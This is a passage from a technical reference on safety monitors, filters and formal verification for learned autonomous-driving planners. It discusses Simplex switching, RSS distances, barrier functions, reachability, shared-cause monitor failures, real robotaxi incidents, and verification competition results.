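*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) describes the most detailed recent experiment, in which a simulated car has a separate safety layer. The layer uses a conventional lidar program that provably detects any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. These detection limits determine the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

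The car's planner was TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model. To imitate a missed detection, the team recorded the model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the lane. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the safety layer and stopped every time with it.

The team then moved the obstacle into the neighbouring lane, where it was harmless. With an earlier version of the layer, which had no information about lanes, the car finished its route in only one run out of ten. The new version takes lane boundaries from the driving model and merely releases the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane, and with it the car finished seven runs out of ten. Ten runs is a small sample, but the older version's extra caution clearly kept the car from finishing its route.

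Safety engineers normally forbid a verified component to use the output of an unverified network. Bansal and colleagues prove that a verified component can use such a network's lane detection and keep its guarantee against missed obstacles, provided that the lane detection is correct and that neither the lane detection nor the obstacle detection depends on the other's output. If both detections are wrong at once, their formulas give this version a higher probability of failure than the version that doesn't use the network's lane detection. Simultaneous errors deserve attention because, in the experiment, one trained model produced both outputs using the same sensors.

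In a separate test, the layer sent the obstacle's position to the planner and let it replan before overriding it. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. This method requires a planner that can accept such a constraint, and TransFuser++ cannot.

All of these guarantees assume working sensors and stationary obstacles. Bansal and colleagues regard road users who cross the vehicle's path as an open problem, so their proof covers a parked van but not a pedestrian who walks out from behind it.

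### Unproven fallbacks and switching back

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that in the classic design, engineers certify the decision module and the simple controller in advance. That rules out many fallbacks that work well but are hard to prove safe, such as one that steers around an obstacle.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback with a check during operation. In the taxi, every planner command would come with a complete backup plan, for example to brake and steer onto the shoulder. The module checks whether carrying out the command and then the plan would keep the taxi safe until it stops. If so, the taxi carries out the command and the module stores the plan. If not, the taxi follows the plan stored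 in the previous cycle, which has already passed the check. A poor fallback controller then causes more interruptions but no collisions, provided that the check is sound and the taxi moves as the check predicts. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though they occasionally issued unsafe commands.

The classic design also never returns control to the network after the simple controller takes over, so every false alarm would leave the taxi stationary. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for returning control, and retrains the network while the system operates so that the simple controller has to take over less often. Phan and colleagues tested the method on a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and on a controller for an artificial pancreas.

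The taxi can pass the check again while it is still braking, because the clear road it needs shrinks faster than the clear road it has. In the dry-road example, this happens once the taxi has slowed to somewhere between 1 and 5 m/s. If the planner then regains control and accelerates, the module will soon brake again, and the taxi will approach the obstacle in a series of jerks. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires the system to be both safe and stable before control returns to the planner. A developer could require several metres of extra clear road, or a full second without a failed check.

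### Aviation's version

Aviation has a standard for this kind of design, ASTM F3269, published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended in 2021 to aircraft systems more generally. It deals with "complex functions", including learned ones, that developers cannot assure by the usual methods. Developers instead have to assure a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, which keep the aircraft within set limits.

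*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the same approach as a possible way to certify advanced controllers that cannot meet current certification standards. Its example of a fallback is Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. When a crash is imminent, Auto GCAS takes over from the unverified controller, which can be the human pilot, and performs a predefined roll and pull-up.

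Choosing a fallback is easier for Auto GCAS than for the taxi. Pulling up is nearly always a good response to approaching ground because the sky above an aircraft is usually empty, whereas no direction on a city street is nearly always free.

### What the safety case gains

With a working Simplex design, the developer no longer has to prove that the value network ranks a slow pass first beside 59 vans in 60. That figure still determines how often the fallback interrupts the trip, but the collision argument rests on other claims:

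- The brakes achieve the assumed deceleration within the assumed delay.
- The module never overestimates the clear road ahead.
- The module finishes its check, and switches if necessary, within one cycle.
- The planner cannot accelerate harder than the assumed limit.
- The state in which the fallback leaves the taxi is safe for everyone nearby.

Most of these are ordinary engineering claims. A test team can measure braking on a wet track, and a programmer can read the switching rule. The argument also still holds after the network is retrained, because the rule depends only on the network's acceleration limit, which a separate limiter can enforce. This is a large advantage over an argument that needs new evidence for every new set of weights. The argument also fits the split into ASIL D and QM described earlier.

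*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that dividing a system into Simplex components does not make those components independent. The safety case still has to cover shared sensors, power, processors, communication, memory and timing. If an overloaded processor delays both the planner and the module, the check may arrive after the cycle in which the taxi needed it.

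Shared perception, already a weakness of the taxi's checker under ISO 26262, is harder to avoid. Czarnecki's research vehicle has a secondary path that uses no machine learning and marks the space where the lidar detects something solid. This creates a problem he names after the "plastic bag". A program that registers only occupied space can't distinguish a drifting bag from a rock, so it may brake for both.

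Even rare false alarms add up across a fleet. At ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, a taxi will brake for nothing about once every 28 hours if one check in a million wrongly triggers the brakes. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, will do so about 360 times a day. Each time, the driver behind has to react to hard braking that has no visible cause. A developer who relaxes the rule to prevent this gives up part of the proof, so better sensing is usually the better fix.

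### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The claim about where the fallback leaves the vehicle is the hardest to prove. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

The taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before the impact, hit the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and stopped 1.78 seconds later with her underneath. Almost immediately, it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) before stopping.

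The pull-over was a fallback that Cruise had designed to move a vehicle out of traffic and into a minimal risk condition (MRC) after certain collisions. After others, the vehicle was supposed to stop and stay where it was. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, which triggered the pull-over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected its stopping place. The taxi ended the manoeuvre only when a difference in wheel rotation put it into a degraded state.

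In Simplex terms, the decision module selected the wrong fallback, partly because it relied on the vehicle's object tracking, which had the pedestrian in the wrong place. A proof that the pull-over never hits a detected obstacle would not have helped her, because the software no longer had her correct location.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 units of the driving software and stated that the taxi would have remained stationary with the corrected version. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that after a collision, a vehicle should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, but the pull-over was already under way. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to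 move its vehicles quickly out of the way.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Staying put was the right response for the Cruise taxi, but two years later it caused problems in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up and some vehicles waited in the road.

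In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a vehicle could not proceed without outside help. One vehicle may account for several of these stops. More than 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that at least three vehicles got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

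A Simplex analysis of one taxi would not have revealed this danger. One taxi stopped at a dark junction is a nuisance, but other drivers can get round it and remote staff can soon send it on its way. This no longer holds when hundreds of taxis stop for the same reason. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet has 1,000 taxis and its remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If each taxi asks for help once every two hours, about eight requests arrive per minute and no taxi waits long. If each asks every ten minutes, 100 arrive per minute and the queue grows by 80 every minute. The event that causes the requests can also prevent staff from responding. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals.

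Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it gave its vehicles information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce the number of stops, but it also relies more on the planner's decisions, which the fallback was meant to back up.

Vehicles have blocked streets since then. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that the mayor asked for statewide standards after gridlock involving Waymo vehicles on the Fourth of July. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) described traffic jams in November around vehicles that could not get through flooded streets.

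*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses part of the problem by checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its trip, as well as whether it avoids a collision. A taxi using such a check might decline to enter a street where it is likely to get stuck. The safety case would still need a fleet-wide claim that enough remote staff are available and reachable when many vehicles stop at once. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined at a March 2026 city hearing to disclose the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, so outsiders cannot check that claim.

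## Checking and correcting the planner's trajectories

A Simplex switch takes control away from the planner entirely. Often a smaller correction is enough, such as rejecting one trajectory and requesting another, or keeping the path and lowering the speed. Robotics researchers call this kind of safeguard a safety filter. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines it as an automated process that monitors a system and modifies a proposed action that would lead to a later failure. A filter needs a test for danger, and the simplest tests are formulas for safe distance.

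### The RSS following distance

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS turns the legal duty of care, which requires drivers to take reasonable care not to harm others, into five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. Each rule becomes a formula that a program can check. The formulas apply to any planner because they depend on how the car moves, not on how the planner chose the movement.

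For the first rule, suppose a car at speed *v*₁ follows another at speed *v*₂. The leader brakes as hard as *b*₂. The follower takes *ρ* seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*, and then brakes at *b*₁ or harder. The smallest safe gap is:

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / 2*b*₁ − *v*₂² / 2*b*₂

If the result is negative, any gap is safe. The first three terms are the distance the follower needs to stop, and the last is the distance the leader covers while stopping. With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader, the minimum safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

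When the gap becomes too short, the follower must give the "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* until the response time is over, and must then brake at *b*₁ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, because it starts with a safe gap and, whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response ends without a collision. With several cars nearby, the planner computes an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for motion along the lane with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

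The proof holds only if the leader never brakes harder than *b*₂. If it brakes at 10 m/s² when the follower has assumed 8, a follower 40.4 metres behind could hit it at 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. Assuming 10 would increase the gap to 45.4 metres. Assuming that the leader could stop instantly would increase it to 65.4 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into the space. The gap is more sensitive to the follower's own braking. If the follower can be guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap shrinks from 40.4 metres to 22. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set these values, because they determine what a driver may assume about everyone else.

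RSS also aims only to keep a car that follows its rules from causing an accident, so another driver can still crash into it. In the parked van example, claim G2 limits how often the taxi hits a hidden pedestrian, whoever is to blame. If the taxi hit someone who ran out faster than RSS assumed, the collision would count against G2 even though the taxi would not be at fault under RSS.

### IEEE 2846 and the pedestrian's top speed

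IEEE 2846, published in 2022 and amended in 2025, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model like RSS must take into account in a set of scenarios, such as how hard the car in front might brake. IEEE's working group on behavioural safety also produced IEEE 3321-2024, a guide to finding suitable values for these assumptions in a particular place and scenario.

Those values can decide whether a pass is safe. Suppose there are 1.5 metres between the side of the van and the taxi's path. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s crosses that space in one second. In that time a taxi at 8 m/s travels 8 metres, almost exactly its stopping distance on a dry road. A child running at 3 m/s crosses it in half a second, while the taxi travels only 4 metres. If the developer assumed that nobody runs, the taxi could comply with the formula and still hit the child.

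IEEE 2846 doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE warns that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. It is therefore most useful for making assumptions explicit. A reviewer who reads "pedestrians move at up to 1.5 m/s" in the safety case can ask for the observations that support it.

### Control barrier functions

An RSS check classifies a gap as safe or unsafe. A control barrier function also measures how close the vehicle is to the limit, so a filter can begin with small corrections. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind.

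The engineer chooses a function *h* of the vehicle's state that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* · *h*

Far from the limit, *h* is large and the inequality allows it to fall quickly. The allowed rate shrinks as *h* approaches zero, and at zero *h* may not fall at all. If a disturbance pushes *h* below zero, the inequality requires it to rise again. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) studied how well such functions work when the vehicle doesn't move quite as the model predicts.

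For the taxi, let *h* = *D* − *v*²/8, where *D* is the distance to the spot where a hidden pedestrian might appear and *v*²/8 is the stopping distance when braking at 4 m/s². With *α* = 1 per second, the inequality becomes a limit on acceleration:

*a* ≤ 4(*h*/*v* − 1)

When the taxi is 30 metres from the spot and travelling at 12 m/s, *h* is 12 and the limit is zero, so the taxi may hold its speed but not increase it. At the same speed, it would have to brake at 2 m/s² if it were 24 metres away and at 4 m/s² if it were 18 metres away.

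The filter passes the planner's command unchanged if it is within the limit. Otherwise, it solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program:

minimise |*u* − *u*ₚ|², subject to the inequality and the limits of the brakes and steering

Here *u*ₚ is the command the planner outputs and *u* is the command the vehicle carries out. If the planner keeps commanding 12 m/s, the filter slows the taxi to about 8 m/s by the time it is 10 metres from the spot, where the sensors can see behind the van. The filter never brakes harder than about 3 m/s². The dry-road switch in the Simplex example did not brake until the taxi was 16 metres away, and then braked at 6 m/s².

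The constant *α* controls how early the filter acts. At 30 metres away, the filter would already require braking at 2 m/s² with *α* = 0.5, while the taxi could still accelerate with *α* = 2. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar single setting for industrial systems whose older filters intervene only at the limit.

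Sometimes the optimisation has no solution. For example, if the taxi first detects the van from 20 metres away while travelling at 12 m/s on a wet road, the inequality requires braking at 3.3 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 3 m/s². *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which this conflict cannot arise, but only for systems with linear equations of motion. A safety case needs either a proof that the filter always has a solution or a fallback for when it does not.

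### A safety value for every state

In the taxi example, the formula for *h* came from school mechanics. Finding one for a car that can also steer among moving road users is much harder. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes a suitable function from a model of the vehicle's motion.

Let *m*(*s*) be the margin in state *s*, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values meaning a collision. The safety value *V*(*s*) is the smallest margin the vehicle will ever have if it responds as well as it can from now on. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) gives the equation that *V* must satisfy:

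*V*(*s*) = min{ *m*(*s*), maxₐ *V*(*s*′) }

where *s*′ is the state that follows action *a*. The safety value is therefore either the present margin or the best value the vehicle can reach in the next step, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane 10 metres ahead of the taxi, and there is no room to steer around them. The present margin is 10 metres whatever the taxi's speed. But if the taxi brakes at 6 m/s² with no delay, it needs 12 metres to stop from 12 m/s, so its safety value is −2 metres. From 8 m/s it needs 5.3 metres, so the value is 4.7 metres.

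The value network from earlier sections adds up rewards, so enough progress and comfort can outweigh a small danger. A safety value is a minimum, so no amount of progress can raise it. The safety network's collision probability depends on what the planner is likely to do next, whereas the safety value depends only on what the vehicle could still do, which is the information a filter needs before it lets the planner continue.

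A filter can use the safety value in two ways, as *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) explains for a robot hand. A "least restrictive" filter, much like the Simplex switch, takes the safest action only when a violation is imminent. The safety value also satisfies the condition for a control barrier function, so the filter can instead make the smallest change to the planner's command that maintains safety.

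The difficulty is the amount of computation. The usual exact method divides the possible states into a grid. With 100 steps each for the taxi's two position coordinates, heading and speed, the grid has 100 million cells. Adding one pedestrian, with two coordinates for position and two for velocity, raises the number of cells to 10 quadrillion. The computer also has to solve the problem again whenever the obstacles change, which happens constantly on a city street.

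### What a learned safety filter loses

A neural network can approximate the safety value in state spaces too large for a grid. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its estimates of the two sides of the equation for *V*. The input can be a compressed version of the camera images, in which case nobody has to write down the vehicle's equations of motion. Such a network is a safety network as this reference uses the term, although it estimates a margin instead of a probability.

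The proof covers the exact Hamilton-Jacobi reachability function but not a neural network's approximation of it. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, point out that a network can overestimate or underestimate safety, so some dangerous states will look safe. This is most likely with rare arrangements of obstacles, and the vehicle gets no warning when it meets one.

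Suppose the true safety value is −2 metres and the network's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The network will then rate the state as safe about one time in 44. If the filter requires an estimated margin of at least 1 metre, the state will pass only about one time in 740, but the filter will also reject many safe trajectories with a true margin of less than a metre. The calculation fails for a type of van missing from the training data, because the network may be wrong by 3 metres every time.

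The training method introduces two further errors. Most versions discount the future to make learning stable, which gives extra weight to the present clearance and can make a coming collision look less serious. The filter's decisions also depend on the narrow band of states where *V* is close to zero, but ordinary driving seldom reaches those states and so provides little training data there. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) therefore uses optimal control theory to sample training data at that boundary.

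Jang and Xiao try to make the remaining errors cautious ones. They train the network to classify as many states as safe as it can without breaking the inequality that guarantees safety, and they search for counterexamples during training. On a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, their filter had far fewer collisions than the alternatives. This lower collision rate is evidence from tests and doesn't prove safety as exact reachability does.

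### Waymo's validation layer and NVIDIA's two stacks

Waymo and NVIDIA both describe commercial systems that check a learned planner's output, and both leave out details that a safety assessor would need.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a generative model that proposes trajectories and a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies them. Waymo's driving model passes learned signals between its parts, as an end-to-end system would, but it also outputs explicit objects and road features. Waymo says it includes these outputs partly to support checking. For example, a program needs the position and speed of the car in front to apply a following-distance formula.

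Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, calls the layer "a separate, AI-based safety system". The system checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". Learned reasoning and fixed limits can work together, for example by using a network to predict where a cyclist will go and a formula to check whether the gap is big enough. But Waymo doesn't explain how it divides the work between them, so an outsider cannot tell whether a network could approve a trajectory that a formula would reject.

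In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Ali Kani describes NVIDIA's driving software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end driving system alongside a "parallel classical safety stack", with redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. A diagram of Halos, NVIDIA's wider safety system, shows the vehicle carrying out either a "validated" end-to-end plan or a fallback plan (NVIDIA, 2025). The decision depends partly on signals about anomalies and uncertainty.

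By September 2026 the description had changed slightly. According to Nikkei Business's report on the E2E Autonomous Driving Summit, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun said that both stacks generate trajectories and an "arbitration layer" evaluates them and selects one in real time. The difference could matter because a validator rejects any end-to-end plan that breaks a limit, however good the plan looks otherwise, while an arbiter that picks the plan with the better score could choose a dangerous one whose score is too high, as the taxi's value network did. Cragun may have meant an arbiter that applies hard limits first, but the report doesn't include that detail.

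| Question for the safety case | Waymo's descriptions | NVIDIA's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| What does the safeguard check? | Every trajectory the driving model proposes | The end-to-end plan, and more recently the plans of both stacks |
| What are the limits? | Physical constraints and traffic laws, without values | "Safety guardrails", without values |
| Is the safeguard learned? | "AI-based", with no list of the learned parts | The parallel stack is "classical"; the arbiter's method is not given |
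| What happens after a rejection? | Not given | The classical stack's plan can take over |
| What do planner and safeguard share? | The driving model also produces "signals for trajectory validation" | Not given in detail |
| How often does it miss a danger or raise a false alarm? | Not given | Not given |

Cercola and colleagues tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 without a second stack and found that it often planned to drive into stationary obstacles it had detected. The parallel stack could help with this fault, because a conventional program that tracks obstacles should reject many of those plans, though NVIDIA gives no figures for how many.

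The company lists outside assessments. TÜV SÜD certified its development process and its operating system, DriveOS 6.0, to ASIL D, and TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. The CLA also had the best overall Euro NCAP result of 2025. None of these shows that the arbiter chooses the right trajectory beside a van. The CLA's "Level 2++" driving also relies on a human driver to supervise it, which provides a safeguard against missed dangers that a robotaxi lacks.

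### The dispute over pure end-to-end driving

Waymo presents its validation layer as a reason to distrust rivals that lack one. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that even the largest AI models still hallucinate and that a vehicle has no refresh button. He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and they could not meet its safety standard at the scale of its operations. The company also objects that it is hard to see how such a system reaches a decision. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which is many years ahead in testing and data.

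Companies that build end-to-end systems reply that written rules fail in the situations where a vehicle most needs help. In Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters story, Wayve's Vijay Badrinarayanan said that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in unforeseen situations, whereas human drivers adapt cautiously. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that adding a rules-based system to a learned one often gives "the worst of both worlds" or just adds cost and complexity. He also considers it naive to expect that each action of a complex intelligent machine can be traced to a single line of code. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy gives the example of judging when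 to briefly use an empty oncoming lane, which a network can learn from human drivers but a programmer would struggle to write down.

Wayve and Waymo are closer than their argument suggests. Kendall accepts that more data alone won't remove hallucinations and that the architecture must support a safety case. Wayve's system produces a map of safe paths as it drives. Waymo uses end-to-end training and now calls its checker AI-based. They still disagree about whether something separate from the driving model should be able to overrule it.

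Rules are brittle, which is a good argument against using them to drive but a weaker one against using them to veto trajectories. A rule-based driver may do something dangerous in an unusual scene. If a rule-based checker fails in the same scene, it may approve a bad trajectory, which leaves the vehicle no worse off than it would be without the checker, or reject a good one, which usually causes a delay. The San Francisco power cut showed that delays can also become dangerous, so the veto should enforce only a few rules. It should require the vehicle to leave enough room to stop, for example, but it shouldn't prohibit crossing the centre line, because a taxi sometimes has to cross it to pass a double-parked van.

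Road data haven't settled the matter. Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that result reflects the whole system, including its sensors, maps and operating area. It doesn't show how many crashes the validation layer prevented. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that he would not call either technology safer than the other.

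### When one failure blinds both

A separate monitor is useful only if it detects the planner's mistakes. Suppose a planner proposes an unsafe trajectory once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one unsafe trajectory in 1,000. If the misses are independent of the planner's failures, an unsafe trajectory gets through once in 10 million hours.

Now suppose that 5% of the planner's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as a pedestrian whom the shared perception software missed. The monitor catches none of these and still misses one in 1,000 of the rest:

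(1/10,000) × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 5.1 in a million hours

An unsafe trajectory now gets through about once in 196,000 hours, about 51 times as often. For scale, NVIDIA puts the human fatality rate at one per 1 million to 10 million hours of driving, although most unsafe trajectories would not kill anyone.

Improving the monitor until it missed only one in a million of the other failures would reduce the combined rate by only about 2%. Reducing the shared failures from 5% to 1% would cut it by nearly four-fifths. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on a separate sensor path before buying a more accurate monitor.

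A planner and its checker can fail for the same reason even when they run on separate hardware. Two networks trained on the same drives may both fail to predict that a pedestrian will step out from behind a van. A learned planner and a hand-written checker can omit the same hazard if one team wrote both the planner's reward and the checker's limits. In December 2025, Waymo said that its driver, its simulator and the "Critic" that grades its driving all come from one foundation model. Waymo has good reasons for this, since each improvement to the model benefits all three, but a blind spot in the model could affect both the driver and the tests meant to expose it.

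Showing that the planner and monitor fail independently also takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that shared causes account for less than 0.1% of the planner's failures, a developer would need to observe about 3,000 failures, none with a cause that also kept the monitor from detecting it. At one failure in 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours of driving. Engineers can create failures much faster in simulation, for example by deleting a pedestrian from the perception output, but only from causes they have thought of.

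### Assuring a learned monitor

If the monitor is itself a neural network, the developer needs evidence for it too. Adding another learned monitor to check it would not remove this need, because the new monitor would also require evidence.

Monitors are easier to test than planners in one respect, because whether a vehicle could still have avoided a collision has a correct answer. In simple scenes with one obstacle, engineers can compute the exact safety value and compare it with the network's estimate. The test set should also include unsafe trajectories that the real planner proposed, because a monitor that catches every random swerve into a wall may still miss an unsafe fast pass that resembles ordinary driving.

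*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) states two conditions that guarantee a trained filter is safe if it meets both. Checking such conditions for every possible state requires neural network verification, which gets harder as the network grows.

Another approach adjusts the filter during operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines a learned safety value with a statistical method that makes predictions more cautious after errors and less cautious after a run of successes. Such methods control the long-run average error rate. That suits a warehouse robot, which can learn from harmless collisions with a padded shelf. A taxi's developer would have to learn from near misses or simulations instead, because hitting a pedestrian is not an acceptable way to discover that the safety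 margin is too small.

The developer can also limit how much depends on the learned monitor. Wabersich and colleagues use a learned approximation to make their filter faster, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version. In the taxi, the learned monitor could be allowed to reject trajectories that satisfy the fixed rule about stopping distance, but never to approve one that violates it. For example, it might detect feet under the van and reject a pass at a speed the rule allows, so that the taxi passes more slowly. With this arrangement, Claim G2.4 would depend on the rule, which engineers can inspect. An error in the learned monitor could not make the taxi pass the van faster than the rule allows, but it could cause needless braking, so the safety case would need a limit on the monitor's false alarms.

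## Mathematical verification and statistical bounds for planning networks

Neural network verification covers every input to a learned planner or monitor within a stated region, so it can rule out failures that nobody thought to test. It works best on small networks with few inputs. For a large planner, developers can instead verify a small controller that follows the planner's trajectories, or use statistics to bound how often a prediction will be wrong.

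### Bounding a network's output

A verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a requirement on the output. It returns a proof that the requirement holds throughout the region, a counterexample, or no answer if time runs out.

Most verifiers push bounds through the network layer by layer. Suppose a toy network turns one input *x*, a scaled measure of how close a van is, into a braking request *y* in m/s². It has two ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative:

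*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x* + 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The requirement is that *y* never exceeds 2.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Interval propagation tracks only the lowest and highest value at each point. Since 2*x* + 1 lies between −1 and 3, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 3. Similarly, *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1. The computed bounds on the output are therefore 0 − 1 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. The proof fails because the upper bound exceeds 2.5, although *y* never exceeds 2. The bound is too loose because it combines the highest *h*₁, which occurs only at *x* = 1, with the lowest *h*₂, which occurs only when *x* is 0.5 or less.

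Branching splits the region, here at *x* = 0.5, where the second neuron switches on. Below 0.5, *h*₂ is zero and *h*₁ is at most 2, so *y* is at most 2. Above 0.5, plain interval arithmetic still gives an upper bound of 3. Better verifiers use formulas in *x* instead of numerical intervals, and compute *y* = (2*x* + 1) − (2*x* − 1) = 2. Both halves now satisfy the requirement, which completes the proof.

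Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 uncertain neurons could need about 10⁹⁰ cases. In practice, many neurons stay either on or off throughout the region, and the verifier doesn't have to split those.

### From ACAS Xu to image networks

The field's standard test case since 2017 has been ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the encounter and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. One of the ten properties to be verified is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can state such a property in physical units and cover a range of encounters at once.

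Checking these properties originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three of the 13 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The networks violated the property in 47 of them.

The table gives results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branching.

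| Networks | Question | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Is the advice right for every encounter in a range? | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Learned safety certificates with two to six state variables | Does the certificate hold in every state? | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | Does the label survive small pixel changes? | 18 | 0 | 0 |
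| Two small vision transformers | Same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Robustly trained image classifiers, many chosen for difficulty | Same | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | Same | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The VGG-16 result shows that a verifier can handle a large network if the region is small enough. But each of those 18 proofs covers only slight changes to one picture. A proof for every image that contains a parked van would require a definition of that set, which nobody can write down. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists both scale and the limited range of properties that engineers can express as current challenges. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, so verifiers are still far from handling the large vision-language-action models.

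The taxi's value network is better suited to verification if it reads a short list of numbers, such as the taxi's speed and the distance to the van, instead of images. The developer could then try to prove that the network scores a slow pass above a fast one for every combination of those numbers within a given range. The proof requires running the same network on both plans and comparing the scores. The competition's original specification language could not express this comparison, but its successor, VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, can.

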